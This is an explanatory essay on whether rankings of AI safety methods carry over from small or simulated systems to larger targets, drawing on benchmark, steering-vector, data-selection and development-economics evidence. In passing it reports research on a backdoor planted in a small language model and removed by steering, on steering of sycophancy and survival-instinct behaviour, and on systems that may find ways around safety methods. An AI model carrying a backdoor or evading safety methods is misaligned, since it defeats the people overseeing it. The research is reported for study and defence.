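# Do Rankings of AI Safety Methods Hold Across Tasks, Robot Bodies and Model Sizes?

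## What it means for a ranking of safety methods to transfer

A safety method is a procedure meant to make an AI system behave more safely. Developers usually choose between methods using evidence from other systems or settings. A company with a very large language model may read comparisons that researchers ran on models a hundredth of its size, and a firm with a warehouse robot may read comparisons from a physics simulator. Both have to assume that the method that did best in those comparisons will also do best on their own system, and that assumption can fail. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared ways of training language models at several sizes. Li tested five of the methods on both a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 7 billion, and the method that ranked last of the five on the smaller model ranked first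 on the larger. Li scored the models on school mathematics, so the result isn't direct evidence about safety, but developers use some of the same methods to make models safer.

One of them is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, such as a refusal and a recipe for poison, and marks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the original model. A comparable method for robots is to constrain learning. For example, a legged robot learns to walk by trial and error and earns reward for speed. The developer sets a limit on falls per hour and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each fall. The penalty grows as long as the robot exceeds the limit.

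### What differs between one test and the next

Tests of safety methods differ mainly in task, embodiment and model scale. The task is what the system has to do and which failure counts against it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) treat ten failures as separate tasks, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). Embodiment is the body that an AI controls, including its mass, its legs or wheels, its motors and sensors, and whether it is physical or simulated. A limit on joint speed that keeps a heavy four-legged robot upright may make a light two-legged one fall, because the lighter robot has to step quickly to catch itself. Model scale is the size of the network, usually measured in parameters. Chen and colleagues searched for their methods using models with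 roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

The method's implementation and the way its results are measured also change, though less visibly. Measurement alone can determine a ranking. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports a test of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. Changing only the harness, the software that presents the questions and scores the answers, produced all six possible rankings of the models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that safety scores on the same benchmark questions differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the model picked from a list of options or answered freely. The two formats also had different scoring procedures, and Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to a change in the models' safety.

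A setting is one combination of system, task, implementation and measure, and the target setting is the one in which the developer will use the method. Two papers on models of different sizes usually differ in other parts of the setting as well. If their rankings disagree, a difference in harness could also be the cause.

### Three claims that go by the name of transfer

Saying that a safety method "transfers" can mean three things. Sign transfer means that the method still works better than no treatment in the new setting, as it did in the old one. Ranking transfer means that it still beats its rivals, and size transfer means that it helps by the same amount. Sign transfer is enough for a developer deciding whether to use the only method available. A developer with five methods and the budget for one needs ranking transfer, and anyone judging whether the treated system will be safe enough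 to release needs size transfer.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, provided the ranking includes "no treatment" as an option. Without that option, a ranking can transfer even if methods that help in one setting do harm in the other. Five methods can all help in both settings but rank differently in each, so the signs of their effects can transfer when the ranking does not. If every method's gain over no treatment stays the same size, the ranking stays the same too.

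Much of the published evidence supports the weakest claim, but people read it as support for a stronger one. Chen and colleagues took a leading method for each of their ten failures and retried it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it kept its gain over the untreated model. This is good evidence of sign transfer, but it doesn't show whether a runner-up would have overtaken the winner at the larger size, because they retested only the selected method.

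Whether the size of a method's effect transfers also depends on the unit. Chen and colleagues report the share of headroom closed, which is the gain over the untreated score divided by the gap between the untreated score and a perfect score. Suppose a method lifts one model from 40 to 70 out of 100 and another from 80 to 90. The second gain is a third of the first in points, but both gains close half the headroom, so the size of the effect transfers only by the second measure.

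### What can change an order

A simple piece of bookkeeping separates the harmless differences between settings from the harmful ones. Write the score of method m in setting s as

score(m, s) = method average(m) + setting average(s) + interaction(m, s)

The method average is the method's mean score over all settings. The setting average is the mean score in that setting minus the overall mean. The interaction is how much better or worse the method does in that setting than expected from the two averages.

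Now compare methods A and B within one setting. Both scores contain the same setting average, so it cancels when one subtracts:

advantage of A over B in s = [average(A) − average(B)] + [interaction(A, s) − interaction(B, s)]

The first bracket is the same in every setting, so if the order of A and B changes between two settings, the second bracket must have changed it. *AI Cartography* (2026) splits the variation in benchmark scores in this way and therefore counts every component that interacts with the benchmark as error when the aim is to rank models.

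The table uses three invented methods as an example. The second column gives their safety scores on a small model, and the last three columns give possible sets of scores on a large target model, each averaging 50.

| Method | Small model | Target, every score 20 lower | Target, gaps halved | Target, A and B change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
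| C | 60 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

If every score is 20 points lower in the target setting, the interaction is zero throughout. Safety is harder to achieve there, which matters a good deal to the developer, but A is still the right choice by the same margin.

The last column shows averages over the two settings of 66 for A, 64 for B and 50 for C. Compared with the overall average, scores are 10 points higher on the small model and 10 points lower on the target. A's score of 52 on the target is 66 − 10 − 4, and B's score of 58 is 64 − 10 + 4. The interactions of −4 for A and +4 for B reduce A's 2-point average lead by 8 points, so A loses by 6 on the target. A leaderboard that averaged the two settings would still rank A first, which would mislead the developer of the large model.

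In the column with halved gaps, A scores 2.5 points less than the averages predict and C scores 2.5 points more, but this interaction does not change the ranking. Plant breeders have long faced the same problem when choosing crop varieties for fields they have not sown, and they have names for the two cases. Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst (2024), in *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models*, distinguish non-crossover interaction, which changes the scale of the differences between varieties, from crossover interaction, which changes their rank. Crossover interaction is the kind that makes selection hard, both for breeders and for developers choosing a safety method.

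Real data come close to both patterns, although the best-documented cases compare models rather than methods. The same algebra applies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tried old and new image classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the classifiers' ranking stayed almost the same. The change was almost entirely a shift in the setting average. There was also a small non-crossover interaction, because each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

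Gringras found the opposite. One condition in that study was a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across the whole study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, so someone looking only at averages would conclude that scaffolds hardly matter.

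### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The Kendall rank correlation puts a number on how far two orders agree. Take every possible pair of methods and ask whether the two settings put the pair in the same order. Then

Kendall rank correlation = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The result is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Three methods make three pairs. If every score drops by 20 points, all three pairs still agree and the correlation is (3 − 0)/3 = 1. If A and B swap places, A–C and B–C still agree but A–B does not, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

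The correlation is easy to over-interpret when only a few methods are compared. Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated settings will produce the same ranking one time in six. The correlation also gives a swap at the bottom of the table the same weight as a swap at the top, though the developer will only use the top method. In the example, the correlation of 0.33 is useful, but less useful than knowing that picking A loses 6 points.

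### Ties

A ranking gives every method a place, even methods whose scores differ by less than the measurement error. The order of those methods is due to chance, so it could easily change in a second test.

In Li's study, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set. The rank correlation between the two sets was zero, which Li describes as an inversion. But a score of about 27% on MATH's 5,000 problems has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points from the choice of problems alone, which is larger than the gap between the first and last methods. Comparing the methods problem by problem would be somewhat more precise, but it is hard to see any order in these scores that could have been inverted. The large differences on GSM8K did not carry over to MATH, which is a failure of size transfer.

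The same study compared DPO with 19 variants of it, training each method five times. DPO ranked twelfth of the twenty, but after a correction for 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower. With five runs each and a strict threshold, the study could have missed real differences of a few points (the top variant led DPO by 4.1), so it doesn't show that the variants are equal. But a gap of a few places in this ranking is not a good reason to choose one variant over another.

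Ties distort the correlation for reasons unrelated to transfer. Suppose four of five methods are exactly equal in both settings, the fifth is clearly worse in both, and no method behaves differently in the second setting. The four pairs that include the worse method will agree between settings, but measurement error orders the other six at random, so on average three agree and three do not. The expected correlation is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that rankings change between settings. Counting only the pairs whose difference clearly exceeds the error gives a correlation of 1.

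Near-ties are fragile for a second reason, which more data will not fix. Under the formula for the advantage, a pair changes places when the interaction is larger than the average gap, so a small interaction is enough when the gap is small. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, combined the questions from five safety benchmarks with the scoring procedures from the same five and ranked 13 language models under the combinations, leaving out one scorer that rated nearly everything unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved, one of them across nine positions. The scorers all graded the same stored answers, so random variation in the models' replies cannot explain why the scorers disagreed.

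*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes the same pattern for six models under twelve wordings of the instructions to an AI judge. The mean Kendall rank correlation was 0.89, which means that on average fewer than one of the fifteen pairs of models changed order, and the reversals were concentrated among the four models in the middle. So a ranking can be reliable about which methods are very good or very bad but almost uninformative about the rest, which are often the methods people are choosing between.

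### What program evaluation has to offer

Economists who study social programs have worked on this problem for decades. They call it external validity, meaning whether a causal result holds for other people, places, treatments and outcomes. For example, a ministry may have to guess what a deworming program would do at home from trials in other countries. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) traces most worries about external validity to treatment effects that vary, which is another name for the interaction term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the concept to trials of AI systems and warns that a finding about one model version on one narrow task may not hold for another. The economics is useful here because it has data from many trials. Vivalt, in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, could measure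 how much the results of the same kind of program differ from place to place, and other economists have studied the bias that arises when researchers choose the places to test.

The analogy with economics is loose in two respects, one that makes transfer easier to study in AI and one that makes it harder. First, testing takes far less time and money in AI. A field trial can take years, while Chen and colleagues allowed each method about half an hour of training on one processor, and Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705. In principle, AI researchers could therefore sample many more settings than economists can, although many runs need not mean many settings: all of Li's used a single family of models. Second, AI targets can differ more from the settings tested. People in a new district are much like those in the trials, but a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence,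 may be able to do things that none of the tested models could, and a robot on a factory floor meets contacts and wear that its simulator left out. Economists call the missing condition overlap, meaning that settings like the target appear among those tested. Without it, researchers have to extrapolate even from a very large sample of settings.

People who have to choose a safety method take one of three positions. Some think rankings carry over, so the method that does best on small or simulated systems is the most likely to do best on the target system. *Position* (2025), a paper urging leading AI companies to release small versions of their models, comes close to this view, claiming that safety interventions found on small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. Others think a ranking holds only in the setting where it was measured, and they would agree with Li's advice to validate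 a method at the scale at which it will run. Still others think they can predict transfer from why a method works, so a developer who knows what the method relies on can check whether the target system has it.

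## The case that rankings carry over

Few people can run experiments on a frontier model, because companies keep the weights secret and training at that size is expensive. Most safety research therefore uses small open models. If the method that works best on a small model also tends to work best on a large one, relying on small models does little harm, and outside researchers can do much of the work of making frontier models safe. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) starts from this premise and proposes a regulation requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small version of it, called an analog model.

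The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data. The company would train it to imitate the original's outputs, a method called distillation, and publish it within one to three months. Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. They argue that most proposed safety rules have failed because people feared they would slow innovation, and that analogs would avoid this problem because they would also be useful to researchers and startups.

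The plan depends on Upadhyay and colleagues' claim of reliable transfer, quoted earlier. They defend it with experiments that moved interventions between models, evidence that different models represent information in similar ways, and the smooth relation between model size and performance.

### Steering vectors moved between models

The most direct evidence concerns steering vectors. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer of the network adds something to it. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher also adds, while the model is running, to make some behavior more or less likely. To find one for refusal, a researcher can record hidden states while the model refuses and while it complies, then subtract one average from the other. With v for the vector and α for its strength, a steered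 layer computes

next state = state + layer's output + α·v

A vector from one model can't be used in another without translation, because the hidden states can differ in length and the same position can mean different things. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows how little carries over without it. A teacher model with a preference for cats wrote lists of numbers, and other models were trained on those lists. In a student that started as the same 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the share of test answers showing the preference rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. In students from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, that share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

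Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found a simple way to translate. A language model has an "unembedding" vector for every token, and it favors the token whose vector best matches the final hidden state. Lee and colleagues took 100,000 tokens that both models share and fitted a matrix A by least squares, choosing the A that minimizes

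sum over tokens t of ‖A·u_source(t) − u_target(t)‖²

where u(t) is the unembedding vector of token t in each model. They then added α·A·v to the target model's hidden state in place of α·v.

Steering can carry over between models because adding a token's unembedding vector to the final state makes that token more likely. Each layer adds to the state without replacing it, so a vector added at an early layer can still affect the output. If tokens have similar relative positions in both models, steering toward "wait" and "delay" in one becomes steering toward the same words in the other.

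Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors for seven behaviors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The behaviors were refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), survival instinct, coordination with other AIs and a preference for immediate reward. Each test question had two possible answers, and the researchers measured how much steering changed the probability of the one that showed the behavior. In most cases, strengthening the transferred vector had a similar effect to strengthening the 8-billion-parameter model's own. They also used transferred vectors to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 models on 1,199 prompts, and in most cases the results were again close to those from the models' own vectors. The strength did not carry over unchanged, since they used 4 on the largest GPT-2 and 20 on the others.

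Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oozeer, one of their co-authors, and others. By their account, the experimenters planted a backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that a trigger in the input made it misbehave, and then found a steering vector that almost eliminated the effect. They used a small neural network to translate the vector for larger models. The translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, within two percentage points of the results from vectors made for those models. Across seven behaviors, translated vectors typically performed within 5 to 10% of vectors made for the target model.

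An earlier paper, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), moved a related kind of edit from GPT-2 large to models with between 124 million and 6 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used Lee and colleagues' mapping to transfer a vector for checking one's own answers to a 14-billion-parameter model. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits the map on hidden states instead of unembeddings. Both models process the same harmless inputs, and a regression predicts the larger model's states from the smaller one's. Researchers could therefore build the map without provoking dangerous behavior in the larger model.

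But translation also fails, sometimes almost completely. Lee and colleagues compared the angles between the vectors for 20,000 tokens across models of the same family. The patterns matched closely in GPT-2 and mostly in Llama 3, but poorly in Gemma 2. Upadhyay and colleagues leave out the Gemma result and describe the similarity as near-perfect from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But in the larger Llama models, only the vectors used to choose the output matched closely, and those used to read the input matched poorly.

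*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) suggests how much a poor match can weaken a vector, although it used a different translation. It moved vectors for controlling a model's language from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to one with 2 billion. For Bulgarian and English, the smaller model's own vector succeeded 31% of the time and the transferred one 1%. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages common in web text transferred better. If the same is true of behaviors, the rare and dangerous ones may be the hardest to control with a transferred vector.

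### Shared representations and smooth curves

Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the successes to convergence between models. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, because the data they learn from have the same underlying structure. If so, a method that acts on the representation of deceit in a small model should have something similar to act on in a large one.

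Upadhyay and colleagues add that small networks have more features to represent than neurons, so they store several features along the same direction. As networks grow, they gradually give each feature its own direction. The researchers see this as support for transfer because they expect the features themselves to stay the same. But it could also hinder transfer. If a small model mixes refusal with some harmless feature and a large model separates the two, a vector that looks like refusal in the small model may translate into a mixture in the large one.

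People who expect rankings to carry over argue that performance changes smoothly with model size. Researchers once reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, and if safety-relevant behavior emerged that way, tests on small models would not reveal it in advance. Some of those jumps resulted from how researchers measured performance. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that another cause was that some models had seen more data resembling the test. When they gave every model the same task-relevant training before testing, the jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of measure could not explain.

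Smoothness makes each method's results easier to forecast, but the methods can still change order. Suppose method A leaves a failure rate of 10% on a model with 1 billion parameters, and method B leaves 14%. With each tenfold increase in size, A's rate falls by a fifth and B's falls by half. At 10 billion parameters, A leaves 8% and B leaves 7%, so the order has changed even though both curves are smooth. A developer would need results at several sizes to predict this change, and a single analog provides results at only one.

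### Weak supervisors and strong students

Upadhyay and colleagues also appeal to work on weak-to-strong generalization, but summarize it incorrectly. They write that supervising GPT-4 with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance on MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. Their source, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), used none of those benchmarks. Its supervisors were small models from the GPT-4 family, some about as capable as GPT-2, and the recovery was smaller.

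The experiment is a model of people supervising machines more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. Their measure is

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at GPT-2's level, imitating the supervisor's labels typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language datasets. Adding a training term that favors the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Imitation usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a part of standard safety training.

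In one respect, this study supports the defenders more than their own summary suggests. Burns and colleagues tuned the confidence term on smaller models and eight of the datasets, holding back the full GPT-4, and it still worked there. That is sign transfer across a very large difference in scale. The evidence on ranking is less favorable. On smaller students, the confidence term did slightly worse than simple imitation, so a comparison at that size would have ranked imitation first. The best method also depended on the task. Training a chain of models of increasing size worked best for chess puzzles, while training the student on the text first, without labels, worked best for predicting preferences.

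### Rankings that survive when scores fall

Defenders of ranking transfer have better evidence from ordinary machine learning than from the steering experiments. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the order of the classifiers barely changed, as described above. Researchers had tuned their classifiers on the same images for years, so the newest ones might have led only because their designers had fitted them to that test. In that case, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy on fresh images, but they lost less than older ones. The same was true of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 on the new one. The classifier that had ranked first on ImageNet fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

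Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new pictures of the same kinds of things. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a more demanding comparison in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, and trained well-known network designs on it from scratch. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of such evidence, counts six designs in the comparison. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier designs were similar in size. This result is closer to what a developer of safety methods needs, because it ranks ways of building a model rather than finished models.

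Rankings are less stable among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared classifiers' accuracy under the original labels with their accuracy under new, more careful ones. The two were closely related among the weaker half of the classifiers, but less so among the stronger ones.

Rankings of language models differ more from benchmark to benchmark, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) investigated why in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, the mean Kendall rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.52. They then trained every model on examples of each task before testing it, so that none had an advantage from having seen similar material. The mean rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics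 benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar effect on mathematics with a procedure that needs no separate training data.

Much of the apparent specialization of language models came from unequal preparation, which supports the view that a common ranking underlies the different benchmarks. But differences in model size also help explain the high agreement. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor in their scores after the extra training rose with the computing power used to build them. A ranking that mostly puts large models above small ones will hold on almost any benchmark. Safety methods applied to the same model can't be separated by model size, so the correlation of 0.76 between rankings of models probably overstates how well rankings of methods would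 agree.

### Choosing training data with small runs

The closest parallel to choosing a safety method by testing it on small models is choosing training data that way. Companies often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that did best. They rarely learn whether another dataset would have been better, because they can't afford to train the large model on all of them. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of every size they studied on all their candidate datasets, though their largest models had only 1 billion parameters. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million parameters up, and three random starting points.

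For about 80% of dataset pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, judged by the average over ten benchmarks. That corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.6. The small-model experiment used roughly 2% of the larger model's computing power. If safety methods behaved the same way, a developer who ranked five of them on the small model should expect about two of the ten pairs to be in the wrong order on the large one.

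Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computing power. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the test models were as large as the target. Magnusson and colleagues found that a benchmark is easier to predict when the datasets produce widely spread scores or when repeated runs give nearly the same score.

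A finer measure sometimes improved the predictions. On two programming benchmarks the small models nearly always failed, so researchers could learn almost nothing about which dataset was better by counting correct answers. When they measured how much probability each small model gave to the correct answer, they predicted the datasets' order at the larger size about 80% of the time. This did not work for two mathematics benchmarks. Someone testing safety methods on an analog could likewise measure the probability of a harmful answer, even if the analog almost never gives one.

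Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, which the example of crossing curves suggests should help. None beat ranking the datasets at a single size with the same computing power. They infer that few datasets changed rank between the small models and the target. Yet the curves they plotted crossed often, and they had trouble telling real crossings from noise.

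### How far the evidence reaches

The steering experiments compare a transferred vector with no vector and with the target model's own vector, so they show that the direction of the effect transfers and, to some extent, its size. Lee and colleagues did not test whether steering beats other safety methods, such as DPO, on both the small and the large model. The studies of images and training data do show that rankings transfer, but they rank by accuracy rather than safety. Unlike with a dataset, the system may find a way around a safety method, and a more capable system may be better at this.

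The size gap is also much larger in the proposal than in the experiments. A model with 5% of the original's parameters is 20 times smaller, and one with 0.5% is 200 times smaller. Lee and colleagues' largest step with Llama 3 was eightfold, and even the largest GPT-2 is only about 12 times the size of the smallest. Magnusson and colleagues' 80% figure is for a step of about sevenfold. Burns and colleagues covered a much wider range but found that the order of two methods changed within it. Upadhyay and colleagues say that safety tools developed on Meta's open Llama models later reached proprietary frontier models, but they don't say how many failed to.

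They acknowledge much of this, writing that behavior unique to frontier models may not appear in analogs and that research on weak-to-strong transfer is still "nascent". These caveats are hard to reconcile with the phrase "reliably transfer".

The defenders' best reply is that an analog is more than a small model. Lee and colleagues had to assume that models in the same family shared much of their training data, whereas the law would require an analog to share its original's. Zhang and colleagues found that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between rankings, and analogs would remove one source of it. Defenders add that mistakes in ranking tend to do little harm. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compares rankings of hundreds of models on a few questions with rankings on the full benchmark, and finds that they agree more often about pairs of models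 that are further apart in performance. If the same is true across model sizes, most of the mistakes a developer makes by following the analog will be between methods that are about equally good. Outside researchers, who cannot test anything on the original, would do better with a guide that is right four times out of five than with none.

This is a good argument for releasing analogs, but it has two gaps as an argument that the best method on the analog will be the best on the original. First, Zhang and colleagues removed a difference between the models they were ranking, but an analog and its original would still differ in size and ability, the differences most likely to affect how well a safety method works. Distillation makes the small model behave more like the large one, but it doesn't guarantee that both produce their answers in the same way, and steering depends on how a model produces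 its answers. Second, mistakes in choosing a method do little harm only if large reversals are rare. An 80% success rate doesn't show that they are, because a reversal of half a point and a reversal of 20 points each count as one error.

A company that owns both models could test directly whether rankings carry over by applying the same safety methods to each and publishing both sets of scores. The first year of voluntary releases and pilot programs that Upadhyay and colleagues suggest would be a good time to do this. The scores would show how often the order changed and how much safety the company would have lost by choosing methods based on their ranking on the analog.

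## The case that results belong to their setting

Development economists once also assumed that results carry over to new settings. Researchers ran a trial of a program, such as paying poor families to keep their children in school, and recommended it elsewhere if it worked. In *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, the economist Eva Vivalt summed up the attitude as "Go evaluate something and, boom, you're done."

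Economists have since run hundreds of trials, often several of the same kind of program, so they can check how well one result predicts the next. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020), the broadest such check, found that effects varied a great deal from study to study. AI researchers have no comparable record for safety methods, so the best evidence for the view that a ranking holds only in the setting where it was measured comes from economics.

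### Real differences and sampling error

Two trials can disagree even if a program works equally well in both places, because each trial measures a limited number of people. Counting successes and failures hides this. The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* quotes a 2014 draft of Vivalt's paper, in which a trial with a statistically significant benefit had a 61% chance of being followed by one with an insignificant result. This figure does not by itself show a failure to generalize, because small trials often miss real effects and the same pattern could appear if the program worked equally well everywhere.

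A random-effects meta-analysis separates the two sources of disagreement. For the result Y of trial i, it assumes

Y_i = μ + η_i + ε_i

Here μ is the average true effect over all settings. η_i is the true effect in setting i minus μ, and its variance is τ². ε_i is sampling error with variance σ², where σ is the trial's standard error. If the trials compare two safety methods, Y is the observed advantage of one over the other, and η_i comes from the interaction terms that can change their ranking.

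The last two terms are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of observed results = τ² + σ²

Researchers can estimate σ² from the data within each trial, then subtract it from the variance of the trials' results to get τ². Suppose many laboratories measure the advantage of method A over method B, each with a standard error of 2 points, and their results have a variance of 29. Sampling error accounts for 2² = 4 of that, so τ² is 25 and τ is 5 points. If the true advantages follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within 5 points of the average. Real trials differ in precision, so Vivalt used a Bayesian model that estimates τ, μ and each trial's true effect together.

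A related statistic, I², is the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example, I² is 25/29, or 86%. It also measures how far to trust a single result. If the average advantage is 6 points and one laboratory finds 12, the model's best estimate for that laboratory's own setting is 6 + 0.86 × 6, or about 11.2. With a lower I², the estimate would be closer to 6.

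I² has no units, so researchers can compare it across outcomes as different as malaria cases and exam scores. But it doesn't measure how much the effects differ. If the laboratories had a standard error of 10 instead of 2, I² would fall from 86% to 20%, even though the true advantages varied just as much. If τ were 0.05 points and the standard error 0.02, I² would again be 86%, even though the differences would be too small to matter to developers.

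A real example is cash paid to families on condition that their children go to school. Slides for a talk on the same study, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019), report an I² of 96% for the payments' effect on enrollment and 88% for their effect on attendance. The enrollment results look less consistent by I² but more consistent by τ², which was 0.0010 for enrollment and 0.0031 for attendance. Enrollment was also one of the few outcomes for which earlier results gave the right sign at least 90% of the time. Vivalt considers τ² the better measure of how a program might do in another setting, but it depends on the units of the outcome, so it is hard to compare between programs with different aims.

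### Vivalt's 635 papers

Vivalt founded a nonprofit, AidGrade, to collect results on 20 types of development program, including bed nets, deworming, school meals, microfinance and contract teachers. The data contain 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, 474 of which report randomized trials. Two people extracted the data from every paper and a third settled their disagreements, Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*.

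Vivalt could use only part of this collection to study generalizability, because papers on the same program often measured different outcomes. In the 2019 slides, 649 results from 277 papers covered the same program and outcome as at least one other paper. Vivalt calls each pairing of a program and an outcome, such as deworming and height, an intervention–outcome combination.

Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, defines generalizability as "the ability to predict results outside of the sample". Gelman and Carlin had already proposed two measures of whether a result would replicate if the study were repeated in the same setting, one for errors of sign and one for errors of size. Vivalt applied both measures to a new setting, using the estimates of τ² and μ for each combination.

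In the 2020 paper, as Hear This Idea quotes it, an inference about another study had the correct sign 61% of the time for the median combination, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of size were worse. For the median combination, predicting a new result from the average of the others would give a root-mean-square error 2.49 times that average. If earlier trials put the benefit at 4 points, the error would be about 10 points. The 2019 slides give slightly better figures, 67% and 2.15, which lead to the same conclusion.

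Hear This Idea goes too far when it adds that in almost 40% of cases, a program that looks good ends up hurting people. A program whose average effect is close to zero will have the "wrong" sign in nearly half of all settings even if it never does much harm. The chance of a correct sign depends on how large τ is compared with μ. In the 2019 slides, Vivalt divided 57 combinations into thirds by average effect and into thirds by τ². Earlier results gave the right sign 98% of the time when the average was in the top third and τ² in the bottom third, but only 53% of the time when the average was in the bottom third and τ² in the top third.

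Only one of the 57 combinations had both a large average and a small τ². Of the 19 with the largest averages, 13 were also in the top third for τ², and for those 13 the sign was right only 66% of the time.

A cruder check in the 2015 article, which needs no model, found that one study's estimate fell inside another's confidence interval about 53% of the time. With the usual 95% intervals, the figure would have been about 83% if the true effect had been the same everywhere and the studies equally precise.

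A result may not hold even in the country where it was found. In a comment on Wiblin's forum post about the interview, Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya "does not even generalize to Kenya very well". Miguel and Kremer, for example, ran the best-known deworming trial in Kenya while El Niño was causing unusual floods, and hookworm infections may have been two or three times as common as normal. Deworming helps most where many people have worms, so the same villages might have benefited less in a drier year. A label such as "Kenya" or "a model with 7 billion parameters" leaves out much of what defines a setting.

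### When someone else runs the program

Vivalt also found that government programs had smaller effects than programs run by academics or nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), even after controlling for sample size. In the 2019 slides, effects of government programs were 0.081 standard deviations smaller than those of the remaining programs in the regression, while effects of academic and NGO programs were 0.018 smaller. The difference of about 0.06 is about half the average effect of 0.12 that Vivalt reported in 2018.

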